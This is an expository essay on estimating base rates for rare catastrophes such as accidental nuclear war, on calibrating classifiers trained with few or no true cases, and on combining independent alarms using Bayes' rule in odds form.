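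To estimate p rather than only bound it from above, a statistician starts with a spread of possible values and updates it. Laplace, the French mathematician, started with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each year without an event multiplies the weight on a value by 1 − p. After n such years, the average value of p is 1/(n + 2), or 1.4% for 70 years. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice when nothing is known about p, puts more of the starting weight near 0 and 1. Its average is 0.5/(n + 1), or 0.7% after the same 70 years.

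Using Laplace's uniform prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary attack and one imaginary quiet year to the record, and the Jeffreys prior adds half of each. With no real attacks in the data, the numerator of each estimate comes entirely from the prior. The twofold gap between the two estimates therefore comes from the choice of prior, not from evidence about missiles.

Laplace's rule also gives zero probability to the event never happening, no matter how long none occurs. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative, described in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), that gives this possibility a positive probability. If an analyst starts with a 50% probability that attacks are impossible, and otherwise follows Laplace, then after 70 years without an attack the chance of one in the next year is 1/72², or about 0.02%.

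The table applies each figure to the warning system described earlier, which detects 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm a year. The last column adds a second, independent signal that is 100 times as likely during an attack as otherwise.

| Method, 70 years without an attack | Yearly chance | One alarm: chance it is real | With the second signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 4.3% | 4.1% | 81% |
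| Laplace | 1.4% | 1.4% | 58% |
| Jeffreys | 0.7% | 0.7% | 41% |
| Haldane | 0.02% | 0.02% | 2% |

A lone alarm is probably false in every row of the table, so the choice of prior hardly matters until a second sensor agrees, when it matters a great deal.

These rules suit someone who knows nothing except the count. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. After 1,826,213 recorded days, his rule gives a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun will not rise tomorrow. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) quotes his caveat that anyone who understood what causes day and night would be far more confident of the sunrise. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats an old counterexample in which the rule gives a ten-year-old an 11 in 12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old a higher chance, 81 in 82. People also know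 a good deal about nuclear forces, and the other sources of a prior are attempts to use that knowledge.

### Why the prior cannot be zero

A prior set to the observed frequency, zero divided by 70, would make the detector useless. Posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so a prior of zero gives a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. An operator who held that prior would dismiss every alarm, including the correct ones.

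Software can set the prior to zero by accident. A program that estimates the base rate as the share of past records that were attacks will store a zero if the records contain no attacks. A program that rounds to four decimal places will also store a zero if the prior for a ten-minute window is 2 in 10 million.

If designers assign zero probability to a reading when there is no attack, its likelihood ratio is infinite, and the posterior probability of an attack is 100% for any prior above zero. *Who Wrote This?* calls it "an audacious claim" to give ordinary prose zero probability of having a human author. The Thule radar's designers came close to this mistake when they overlooked the moon as a source of radar echoes.

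### Chains of events

An event tree breaks the rare event into a chain of steps, some of which have happened often enough to count. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, describe one by the engineer Martin Hellman, for a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Hellman multiplied four numbers:

yearly rate = (rate of initiating events) × P(crisis) × P(a nuclear weapon is used) × P(full-scale war)

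Hellman took the first two numbers, 0.06 a year and 0.33, from history. He had no record for the others, so he tried values from 0.1 to 0.5. The product runs from 0.02% to 0.5% a year, so between one alarm in about 5,000 and one in about 200 would be real. The 0.06 comes from only three initiating events in 50 years. Baum and colleagues point out that a slightly different history could have produced one or five, and they think Hellman should have used ranges for the first two numbers as well.

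Barrett and colleagues built a larger tree for a war that begins when one side believes a false alarm. For each side, the model follows an alarm from the first sensor reading to the national leader, with separate branches for calm and crisis. The last step is the chance that a leader who receives a serious false warning launches missiles. For calm periods they found one relevant case, in 1995, when Russian leaders took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack but did not launch. From that one case, Laplace's method gives an average chance of one in three that the next such warning ends in a launch. For a crisis they had no cases and used an average of one half.

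The result is a median of 0.9% a year, a mean of 2%, and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The chance that a leader launches was among the inputs that affected the result most, so the uncertainty that the rule of succession left in the count of quiet years is now in the last step of the chain. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs are probably too high, but think the model may still understate the risk because it omits many ways the system could fail.

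### An estimate from close calls

Near misses offer more data than wars do. Lundgren used them to estimate the chance that a false alarm or accident would have started a nuclear war during the 44 years of the Cold War. He began with a published list of 20 mishaps, doubled it to allow for Soviet secrecy, and arrived at about 40 mishaps in crises, 40 in calmer times, and six incidents involving apparent missile attacks or preparations for one. He counted a mishap in a crisis as one unit of risk, a mishap outside a crisis as half a unit, and a missile warning as five units, because leaders would have so little time to check it. He counted one of the six incidents, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders for eleven days, as three warnings, which brought the total to 100 units.

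Lundgren counts one of these incidents, the satellite alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983, as having ended in a mistaken belief that an attack was under way. The prior is a 10% chance of a mistake per unit, weighted as five units of evidence, and updating it gives 1.5/105, or 1.4%. Most mistakes would not have led to war, so Lundgren scales each unit by the chance that a mistake would, which leaves about 35 units. Multiplying 35 by 1.4% gives an expected 0.5 wars. After averaging over the uncertainty in the 1.4%, Lundgren reports a 34.9% chance of war, or about 1% a year.

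The 1% agrees with the missile example, but it depends heavily on which incidents are counted. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Lundgren counts this as a mistake because Petrov had no hard evidence and was departing from procedure, but one could say that the warning system, which included Petrov, worked. Without that one incident, the estimate falls from 34.9% to 14.6%, or about 0.4% a year.

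Adding more harmless incidents barely changes the estimate. If there had been twice as many in every category, each would look half as dangerous, and the method would still give about 36%. The estimate depends on how many alarms somebody believed. A reply to the online post *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* argues that the known close calls are an undercount, since other countries declassify less than the United States does and researchers struggle to recognize close calls even in released files. One more hidden case like Petrov's would raise the estimate to about 50%. Historians also disagree about the known cases. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents but decline to rate how close each came to war, because some experts think many came very close and others think none has since 1945.

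The number is also a problem as a warning officer's prior because it combines incidents from both countries. An American officer wants to know whether the Soviet Union has launched, and an American computer fault is not a precursor of a Soviet launch but the kind of false alarm the officer is trying to rule out. Splitting Lundgren's units by country, and assuming that each side had half of the mishaps outside crises, gives about 35% from Soviet incidents and about 12% from American ones. An American officer's prior for a mistaken Soviet launch would then be about 1% a year, and a Soviet officer's prior for a mistaken American launch about 0.3%. The difference comes entirely from one night in 1983 and Soviet fears about one exercise. Neither prior includes deliberate attacks.

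Large wars are another possible reference class. Lundgren cites a count of nine general wars among the great powers between 1495 and 1945, or a 2.6% chance of one starting in each year that began in peace, although the rate in 150-year stretches varied from 0.8% to 6.0%. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) fits a constant-risk model to wars since 1823, which gives a war the size of the Second World War about every 161 years, or 0.6% a year. Most of its simulated histories include a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940, so that peace is weak evidence that the danger has fallen. An analyst still has to guess how many large wars would bring a missile attack. Lundgren guesses 65% for a general conventional war.

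### Asking forecasters

Forecasters can combine the available evidence informally. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year over twenty years. About one alarm in 400 would be real at the experts' prior, and about one in 2,000 at the superforecasters'. Estimates from earlier surveys, converted to yearly rates, range from about 0.05% to 2.2%, partly because each survey defined the event differently.

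Medians hide most of the disagreement among experts. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which 36 experts judged how hypothetical crises would escalate. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Some of that gap means little, since anyone who writes one in 10 billion simply thinks it won't happen. But the estimates were also unrelated to the participants' fields of expertise. There have been too few nuclear crises for anyone to learn from mistakes as weather forecasters do every day, so a good record on elections or ceasefires is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting nuclear escalation.

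### Priors in a crisis

All these estimates average over calm and dangerous periods. Williams and colleagues found that the median participant expected a violent conflict between Russia and NATO to triple the risk of catastrophe. That extra risk would be concentrated in time. If the conflict lasted three months and raised the experts' estimate from 5% to 15%, with the added ten points falling entirely within those months, the monthly risk during the conflict would be more than 150 times the risk in calm months.

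However, the odds that an alarm is real depend on the rate of attacks divided by the rate of false alarms, so an alarm does not become 150 times more credible. Baum and colleagues argue that tension raises both rates and makes leaders more likely to believe a false alarm and act on it.

In the US warning system, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, according to Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command cited in Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013). Positive signs from any two of them justified a high-confidence warning. Intelligence of rising tension therefore worked like a prior, and in a crisis a single false sensor alarm could be enough to "confirm" an attack. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, so in a crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained outage as a sign of attack.

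Suppose a 30-day crisis carries a 2% chance of attack, about 24 times the calm rate. If the system still averages one false alarm a year, an alarm during that month has about a 19% chance of being real. That is far higher than the 1% in calm times, but still well short of what most people would call high confidence.

Barrett and colleagues assume that in a crisis the system also treats a single sensor reading as a warning if officers cannot explain it before time runs out. Between 1977 and 1983, the US system produced an average of 143 readings a year serious enough for a conference, or about twelve in 30 days. Officers typically took about three and a half minutes to resolve one. They would have some 20 minutes to decide about a land-based missile, and would almost always finish in time. With a missile from a nearby submarine, they might have a little over three minutes, and would fail about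 40% of the time. An alarm in that month would be real about 14% of the time if all twelve readings pointed to land-based missiles, but only about 0.4% of the time if all twelve pointed to submarines. The second figure is lower than in peacetime, even though the attack itself was 24 times as likely.

Believing a false alarm is also more dangerous in a crisis. For ordinary mishaps, Lundgren estimates that a mistaken belief in an attack has a 10% chance of leading to war in calm times and a 30% chance in a crisis. For a false missile warning during a crisis, with both sides ready to launch on warning, he uses 80%. These figures are his judgments, without data behind them, but it is hard to dispute that the risk is higher in a crisis.

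### Fixed, moving or a range

A fixed prior, with the same yearly figure in peace and crisis, keeps a tense week from turning a sensor fault into a confirmed attack. Intelligence and sensor alarms can also be wrong for related reasons. Soviet leaders who already feared a first strike, for example, took a NATO exercise as possible cover for one. If the prior already includes that fear, the operator counts it twice. A fixed prior also makes alarms from different years comparable, because any change in the posterior then reflects a change in the evidence. But when conditions change, a prior that is right on average may be a hundred times too low in the one month when an attack is likely. Officers who know this will adjust it in their heads, where nobody can check the adjustment.

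In principle, the prior should be updated as intelligence comes in, and people already produce such numbers quickly. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* describes forecasts on India and Pakistan, and on Israel and Iran, delivered within 12 hours. In *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Forecasts March 2022* (2022), a forecasting team set a baseline for a US–Russian nuclear exchange and then raised it for the war in Ukraine. The team considered 0.38% a year too high for the post-Cold War baseline because countries had learned from close calls.

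Nobody can test whether adjustments to the prior are the right size. The Carnegie Endowment recounts the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in fall 2022 US intelligence saw a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops at Kherson. The estimate apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. The troops were never encircled, so the estimate was never tested. An officer watching for missiles headed to North America would have been wrong to adopt it as a prior, because it was conditional on the encirclement and concerned a battlefield in Ukraine.

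Baum and colleagues favor trying a range of values and seeing whether the answer changes. Lundgren's own estimate for crises and mishaps together over the Cold War runs from 7% to 91% when he halves or doubles his seven inputs, but he warns that such a range does not justify picking whichever end one prefers. For a single best estimate, he recommends the mean. High values dominate the mean, so an analyst who gives equal credit to 2% a year and one in a million should use about 1%, not the much lower geometric mean. One pessimist with a poor argument can therefore dominate a group's estimate, which is a good reason to examine the high figures most closely.

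The range of priors is most useful when the officer calculates the posterior for each prior in it. With the four priors in the table, the probability that a lone alarm is real is between 0.02% and 4%, and the right response throughout that range is to check the other sensors. After a second signal with a likelihood ratio of 100, the probability is between 2% and 81%, and the right response may depend on a prior that nobody can verify. A third signal of the same strength, if it is independent, narrows the range to between 66% and 99.8%.

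## Calibrating a classifier that has few or no true cases

The posterior depends on the strength of the alarm as well as on the prior. For a machine-learning classifier, that strength has to come from its score, and developers learn what a score means by comparing the scores of real events with those of harmless cases. When they have few or no real events, they usually build an artificial training set in which threats are common. A classifier trained on such a set outputs probabilities that are far too high for deployment, where threats are rare.

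### Why balanced training inflates probabilities

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its average error. If one case in a million is a threat, a classifier that always answers "harmless" already has almost no average error, so training has little left to improve. Developers therefore rebalance the data by copying the threats, discarding most of the harmless cases (undersampling), generating artificial threats, or giving errors on threats more weight (class weighting). The classifier then learns the base rate of the rebalanced set along with the differences between threats and harmless cases. If half the training cases are threats, a case with no distinguishing features scores 50%, though its real probability may be one in a million.

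*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) measures how much class weights distort the probabilities of models that estimate heart disease risk. It uses the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Models trained with balanced class weights had an ECE of 0.234 to 0.291, so their probabilities were off by more than 20 percentage points on average. When two of them were refitted without the weights, their ECEs fell to 0.0031 and 0.0019.

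Researchers rarely check for this problem. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on a popular method for generating artificial cases and finds that none of 71 empirical studies evaluated a method by its calibration. The review cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which models trained without rebalancing were at least as well calibrated as rebalanced ones in every scenario. It also notes that developers who want to catch more rare cases can instead lower the threshold without changing the probabilities.

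### Correcting for the real base rate

The correction follows from Bayes' rule in odds form. Write π_t for the share of threats in the training set, π for the base rate where the classifier will run, and LR for the likelihood ratio of a given score. A well-trained classifier outputs these odds:

odds in training = π_t / (1 − π_t) × LR

The odds an operator needs are

odds in use = π / (1 − π) × LR

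Dividing one line by the other cancels the likelihood ratio:

odds in use = odds in training × [π / (1 − π)] / [π_t / (1 − π_t)]

When half the training cases are threats, π_t / (1 − π_t) is 1, so the classifier's output odds equal the likelihood ratio. A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. If one case in a million is a real threat, the prior odds are 1 to 999,999. Multiplying these by 99 gives posterior odds of about 0.000099, or a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

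| Score after half-threat training | Real probability if 1 case in 100 is a threat | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 99% | 50% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% | 50% |

A screen that rounds to whole percentages would show both of the last two scores as 100%, even though one is 500 times as likely as the other to be a real threat at a base rate of one in a million. Software can avoid this by storing the logarithm of the odds. Correcting for the base rate then means subtracting a constant, which is 13.8 in this example.

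The usual sources for this method include two papers from 2001. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* gives the formula for any classifier that outputs probabilities. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, by the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng, shows that in a logistic regression the correction changes only the constant term. A researcher studying the outbreak of wars can therefore collect every war and only a sample of the peaceful cases, then adjust one number. King and Zeng also warn of the opposite error, that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events when the data contain few of them.

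Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker (2002) estimate an unknown base rate from a classifier's scores on new, unlabeled cases. Their procedure corrects the scores using a guessed base rate, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. This works well when positives are reasonably common. When only one case in a million is positive, small errors in the scores of harmless cases can outweigh the few real events, so the base rate still has to come from the methods in the previous section.

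The correction assumes that threats look the same in training and in use, as do harmless cases, and that only the mix of the two has changed. The data in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (Yi and Seo, 2026) violate this assumption. Yi and Seo trained a model on readings from weather stations along South Korean expressways to estimate, every half hour, the chance that ice would form within three hours. Ice formed within that time after 0.88% of the checks. They then applied the model unchanged to 127 other stations, mostly on stretches where ice is frequent, and there ice formed after 1.38% of the checks.

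If the two networks had differed only in base rate, a threshold that caught 80% of icing events would have had the same false positive rate in both. Yi and Seo's counts of false alarms imply a rate of about 8% in the first network and 14% in the second. The second network had no air temperature or humidity sensors of its own, so the model ran on values from a weather grid, and adjusting for the base rate cannot correct for that change in inputs.

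### Simulated threats

SMOTE, the method in the 25-year review, creates an artificial threat by choosing a point on the line between two similar real ones. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared it with other ways of rebalancing on five public datasets with 1.9 to 70 harmless cases per positive. The average calibration error was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. The base-rate formula corrects the error from undersampling, because undersampling changes only the number of harmless cases. It did not correct the error from SMOTE, because the artificial cases also change what a typical positive looks like. Refitting the probabilities on held-back real cases reduced the SMOTE error to 0.021.

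Undersampling did the most damage on a dataset with only 34 positives among 2,417 cases, where it raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because a second balanced sample of the same size gave nearly the same error. But that sample was also half positives, so the comparison can't show whether size or balance caused the error. A classifier that learned nothing and scored every case 50% would have an error of 0.486 on this dataset, so balance alone could explain the result.

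Liu also found that class weights barely changed calibration, raising the average error only to 0.058, whereas in the heart disease models they caused errors above 0.23. How much class weights inflate probabilities evidently depends on the model and the data. If a classifier's probabilities only partly reflect the training base rate, applying the whole correction makes them too low, so developers should test the correction on real outcomes where they have any.

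When an attack has never happened, developers have no true cases to calibrate a classifier on and must rely on drills, role-play or text written by a language model. The likelihood ratio in the base-rate formula then comes from simulated attacks. Suppose 99% of simulated attacks score above a threshold that 1 in 10,000 harmless cases exceeds, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9,900. If only 20% of real attacks would score that high, the true ratio is 2,000 and the stated odds are about five times too high. This error is no larger than the uncertainty in most priors.

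The error can be much larger if the classifier has learned to recognize the simulation. Attack prompts written by one language model may share phrases that no real attacker uses, and a classifier that relies on those phrases would have a likelihood ratio near 1 for real attacks. Developers can partly test for this by having the same simulator produce harmless cases. If the classifier flags many of them, it is probably reacting to the simulator.

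*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* tries to create a balanced classification task without generating or discarding cases. A language model reads a patient's notes and predicts whether the patient will have a cardiac arrest. A simpler classifier then judges whether that prediction is right and reverses it if not. Right and wrong predictions are typically about equally common, so the classifier's task is balanced.

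However, the real events are still just as scarce. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have an arrest and the language model is wrong about 500 of them. At most 20 of those errors are missed arrests, so at least 480 are false alarms. The second classifier can become good at spotting false alarms, but it has only the same 20 arrests from which to learn what an arrest looks like.

### What recalibration can and cannot do

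Recalibration uses cases with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number. It cannot undo the effect of balanced training, because a score of 50% has log-odds of zero, which stay zero after division. The score therefore remains 50%, but in the example above it should fall to one in a million.

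Tests on ordinary data support this. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) examines models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. It found that temperature scaling failed on models trained with class weights, and that isotonic regression worked best on four of the five models. In the heart disease study, isotonic regression reduced every model's calibration error to 0.005 or less without changing discrimination.

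Pollanen proves why discrimination stays the same. Let S be the score, t the threshold, and f any conversion that always gives a higher score a higher probability. Then S is at least t exactly when f(S) is at least f(t). The converted scores therefore flag the same cases as the raw ones:

P(f(S) ≥ f(t) | E) = P(S ≥ t | E)

P(f(S) ≥ f(t) | no E) = P(S ≥ t | no E)

The first line is the sensitivity and the second is the false positive rate. Neither changes, so their ratio, the likelihood ratio, stays the same. Isotonic regression is a slight exception because it gives cases on the same step of the staircase the same probability, so a threshold can no longer separate them. This can lose information but cannot add any.

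Recalibration corrects the stated probability but does not make the classifier any better at separating threats from harmless cases. If the classifier's likelihood ratio is at most 100 at every threshold and the base rate is one in a million, at most about 1 alarm in 10,000 will be real, however the classifier is recalibrated. To improve on that, developers need better data or a second source of evidence.

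Recalibration also needs real cases. With none, isotonic regression gives every score a probability of zero. With a few, the probabilities it gives the highest scores depend on luck. If the highest-scoring case in the calibration set is real, every later case with at least that score gets a probability of 100%. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) tested isotonic regression on models that rank many possible labels, fitting it separately for each label. The method noticeably worsened the rankings on 3 of 11 datasets. On one of these, with a median of five positives per label, ranking accuracy fell from 0.593 to 0.549. Two other datasets with five or six positives improved, so the study could not recommend a minimum number of positives.

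Yi and Seo trained three models of icing, a rare event, for comparison: one with extra weight on icing cases, a plain one without weights, and an unweighted one with isotonic regression. They used the plain model for their main analysis and published no results for the other two, so the study doesn't show which is best. The plain model's squared errors were about 4% smaller than those of a forecast that always gave the base rate.

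A language model asked to state a probability has another limit, because it usually picks from a short list of round numbers. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which uses a model to extract facts from police crash reports, derives a formula for the effect on calibration. If the smallest nonzero probability the model gives is δ and the base rate is ρ, a calibrated model must give exactly zero to at least 1 − ρ/δ of the cases. If the model answers in whole percentages and the event has a base rate of one in a million, that share is 99.99%. None of those cases could be a true event, so the model would have to make no mistakes on 9,999 of every 10,000 cases.

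### How many cases it takes to prove an error rate

Operators can still verify part of the likelihood ratio by counting errors. The rule of three, used earlier to bound the yearly chance of an attack, also bounds the false positive rate. If the classifier raises no alarms in 3 million harmless cases, that rate is below one in a million with 95% confidence. The same calculation bounds the rate of missed attacks if the classifier detects every simulated attack in a set of drills.

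| Claim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 harmless cases | 4,700 |
| False positive rate below 1 in a million | 3 million harmless cases | 4.7 million |
| Sensitivity above 90% | 29 drills | 46 |
| Sensitivity above 99% | 299 drills | 473 |
| Sensitivity above 99.9% | 3,000 drills | 4,700 |

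Thirty drills without a miss show a sensitivity of at least 90%, and one miss lowers that bound to 85%. This is precise enough for calculating how many alarms are real, because raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases the likelihood ratio by only a ninth. The drills are much less reassuring about missed attacks, since a system that misses one attack in fifty would still pass all thirty about 55% of the time. Even 3,000 successful drills would show only that the system detects drills, and real attacks may differ from them.

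A large AI service may handle three million harmless cases in a day, but a missile warning system that counts ten-minute windows would need 57 years to collect that many. The total also overstates the evidence if the cases are related. Yi and Seo had 1,478,456 half-hourly checks, but these came from 119 stations over three winters, and readings from one station on one night resemble each other. They resampled whole stations instead of single checks to estimate their margins of error. Three million conversations from a few thousand customers contain much less evidence than three million from separate people. A test of any size also can't show how a classifier would respond to a sensor fault that didn't occur during the test.

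The operator can set the alarm threshold using harmless cases and drills. A threshold at the highest score among 3 million fresh harmless cases, none of them used in training, keeps the false positive rate below one in a million with 95% confidence. A threshold at the lowest score among 30 drills keeps the miss rate below 10% with the same confidence, provided that real attacks score like drills.

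### Why average error says little about the highest scores

The expected calibration error usually groups cases into ten bins by score and weights each bin's error by its share of the cases. Suppose 100 cases out of a million score 99%, but only one is real. The stated probability is about a hundred times too high for the cases that raise alarms, yet they add less than 0.0001 to the expected calibration error. The heart disease study's result of 0.005 or less is excellent for a common illness, but for a one-in-a-million threat, a classifier could have an error of 0.005 while giving 5,000 harmless cases in every million a probability of 100%.

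Correcting the scores for a very low base rate makes binned calibration error even less useful. At a base rate of one in a million, a likelihood ratio of 100,000 gives a posterior of 9%, so nearly all cases, including the alarms, fall into the bottom bin (0 to 10%). The measure then reflects little more than whether the average probability matches the base rate, so a program that always outputs zero has a calibration error of only one in a million.

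The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, has the same weakness. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) therefore calculates it separately for patients with and without a condition. Errors were much larger for patients with the condition. Giving those patients more weight in training reduced errors for them but increased errors for everyone else, and the overall score got worse.

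*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* recommends evaluating only the cases the model flags when positives are rare, since those are the ones an office has to handle. For a threat classifier with no real cases, this check can only show that the stated probabilities are too high. If investigators examine 3,000 flagged cases and find no real threats, probably fewer than 1 flag in 1,000 is real. That refutes a classifier that gives such cases a 99% probability, but it can't confirm a stated probability of 1 in 10,000.

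Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, tackles a related problem in choosing thresholds. Developers often pick the threshold with the best F1 score, a combination of PPV and sensitivity. In simulations, that threshold moved from 0.55 to 0.99 as the base rate fell from 1 in 100 to one in a million, even though the scores of real and harmless cases followed the same distributions throughout. On the records of 45,000 borrowers, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 as Nikolopoulos removed defaults from the data. The paper proposes a metric that leaves out the base rate:

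M = sensitivity / (α × false positive rate + 1 − α)

The user chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how heavily false alarms count. With α at 0.5, the best threshold in the first simulation averaged 0.39 across all base rates.

The threshold is stable because the metric does not depend on how rare the event is. In Nikolopoulos's simulations, a threshold of 0.39 has a sensitivity of 91% and a false positive rate of 8%. At a base rate of one in a million, about 1 alarm in 86,000 would be real. Nikolopoulos defends the metric by assuming that a missed event does more harm the rarer it is, roughly in inverse proportion to the base rate. That assumption may suit a bank regulator, for whom a default in a supposedly safe portfolio is alarming, but a missile attack does the same damage however unlikely it was. Nikolopoulos also reports that AUC rises toward 1 as events become rarer. AUC does not depend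 on the base rate, so this is probably an artifact of simulations with as few as 20 true events each.

### Estimating error rates beyond the data

An operator who has 10,000 harmless cases and wants a false positive rate of one in a million must estimate how often scores exceed anything in the data. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate rare floods, offers a formula. Choose a high score u that some harmless cases exceed, and fit a curve to how far above it they go. For a still higher threshold τ,

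P(score > τ | score > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(τ − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is the scale of the excesses and ξ is the shape of the tail. A larger ξ makes very high scores more common.

The threshold τ depends heavily on ξ. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 harmless cases exceed u. To reach a false-alarm rate of one in a million overall, only 1 in 10,000 of the cases above u may exceed τ. If ξ is 0, τ should be 9.2σ above u. If ξ is really 0.2, about 54 harmless cases in a million exceed that threshold, 54 times the target. With 100 cases to fit, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could hardly distinguish the two values. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls such a threshold "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". The formula also assumes that future harmless cases come from the same source as past ones, so it could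 not have predicted the radar echo of the rising moon from the sizes of earlier false echoes.

*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) uses the theory to reduce misses. Methods that make no assumption about the shape of the tail, such as setting the threshold at the lowest drill score, can't guarantee a miss rate much below one divided by the number of real cases. With 30 drills, we can be only 3% confident that such a threshold misses fewer than 1 attack in 1,000.

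Gruffaz and colleagues lower the threshold by a further margin. They first test whether the extreme scores of real and harmless cases differ, and if not, they flag everything. Otherwise they take the most extreme real scores, about 10 if there are 100 real cases, measure how quickly these thin out, and extend that trend beyond the most extreme one. They tested the method on credit card fraud (492 frauds among 284,807 transactions), corruption (428 cases among 303,036 records) and two small cancer screening datasets. They compared methods by how many harmless cases each cleared for each real case it missed. The new method did especially well on corruption and one of the screening datasets, and slightly less well on card fraud.

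The method assumes that the scores of real cases have a thin tail and form one cluster, but a new kind of attack could form its own cluster, well outside the margin. The method also needs correct labels, because a single mislabeled case can move the threshold. Gruffaz and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are impossible to verify in practice, and they describe their theoretical analysis as an optimistic scenario.

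Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested whether an error guarantee holds on new cases. Their detector reads the internal activations of an AI model controlling a robot and raises an alarm before the robot fails at its task. They used recorded successes and failures to choose thresholds that should keep both false alarms and late or missed detections within set limits, with a stated confidence. Both limits held in every run that passed this procedure, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for earlier detectors.

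On tasks absent from calibration, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of the certified runs. The earlier detectors did much worse, at 0% to 21%, but a limit that fails in at least one run in seven is not a guarantee. Podolinsky and colleagues could also collect as many robot failures as they needed, and their dataset has 3,180 annotated attempts. The developers of a threat classifier may have no examples of real attacks, and the next attack may be of a kind that none of their simulations included.

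## Checking an alarm against independent sensors and second-stage classifiers

An operator who can't improve a classifier can still check its alarms against another sensor, or against a second classifier that has more information. The check's value depends on its accuracy and on whether it fails for the same reasons as the original classifier.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule in odds form works for a second piece of evidence in the same way as for the first. Write A for the alarm and B for the confirmation:

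odds(E | A, B) = odds(E) × [P(A | E) / P(A | no E)] × [P(B | E, A) / P(B | no E, A)]

The last bracket compares how often a confirmation follows a real alarm with how often it follows a false one. If the two checks make their errors independently, the second check's error rates are the same whether or not the first raised an alarm, so an operator can measure each check separately and multiply the two likelihood ratios.

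In the missile example, an alarm raised the probability of an attack to about 1%, or odds of 0.0099. Suppose a radar then confirms 95% of real attacks and one in 1,000 false alarms. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.001, or 950. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 9.4, a probability of about 90%. Over a thousand years, the radar would confirm about 9.4 real alarms and one false one.

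The absence of a radar detection is also evidence, because it occurs in 5% of attacks and 99.9% of false alarms. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.05, which lowers the probability of an attack from 1% to about 1 in 2,000. This applies only once any missiles would be within the radar's view. According to Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report, radar first detects submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and land-based missiles several minutes after that.

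Requiring confirmation means missing more attacks. If satellites detect 99% of attacks and radar confirms 95% of those, a rule that requires both misses about 6% of attacks, compared with 1% for satellites alone.

### When both checks share a fault

The figure of 90% assumes that whatever caused the false alarm has no effect on the radar. Suppose instead that 2% of false alarms come from a common-cause fault, such as a computer failure that also produces a false radar confirmation. Write c for that 2% and f for the radar's ordinary rate of false confirmations, one in 1,000. Then

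P(B | no E, A) = c + (1 − c) × f = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021

The radar's likelihood ratio drops from 950 to about 45, which lowers the probability of an attack from 90% to about 31%. Over a thousand years, the radar would confirm 21 false alarms instead of one.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Radar's likelihood ratio | Chance a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 90% |
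| 0.1% | 475 | 82% |
| 0.5% | 158 | 61% |
| 2% | 45 | 31% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

However accurate the second check is, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/c, where c is the common-cause share. If c is 2%, a radar ten times better at rejecting ordinary false alarms would raise the probability that the alarm is real only from 31% to 32%. Cutting c to 0.2% would raise the probability from 31% to 76%.

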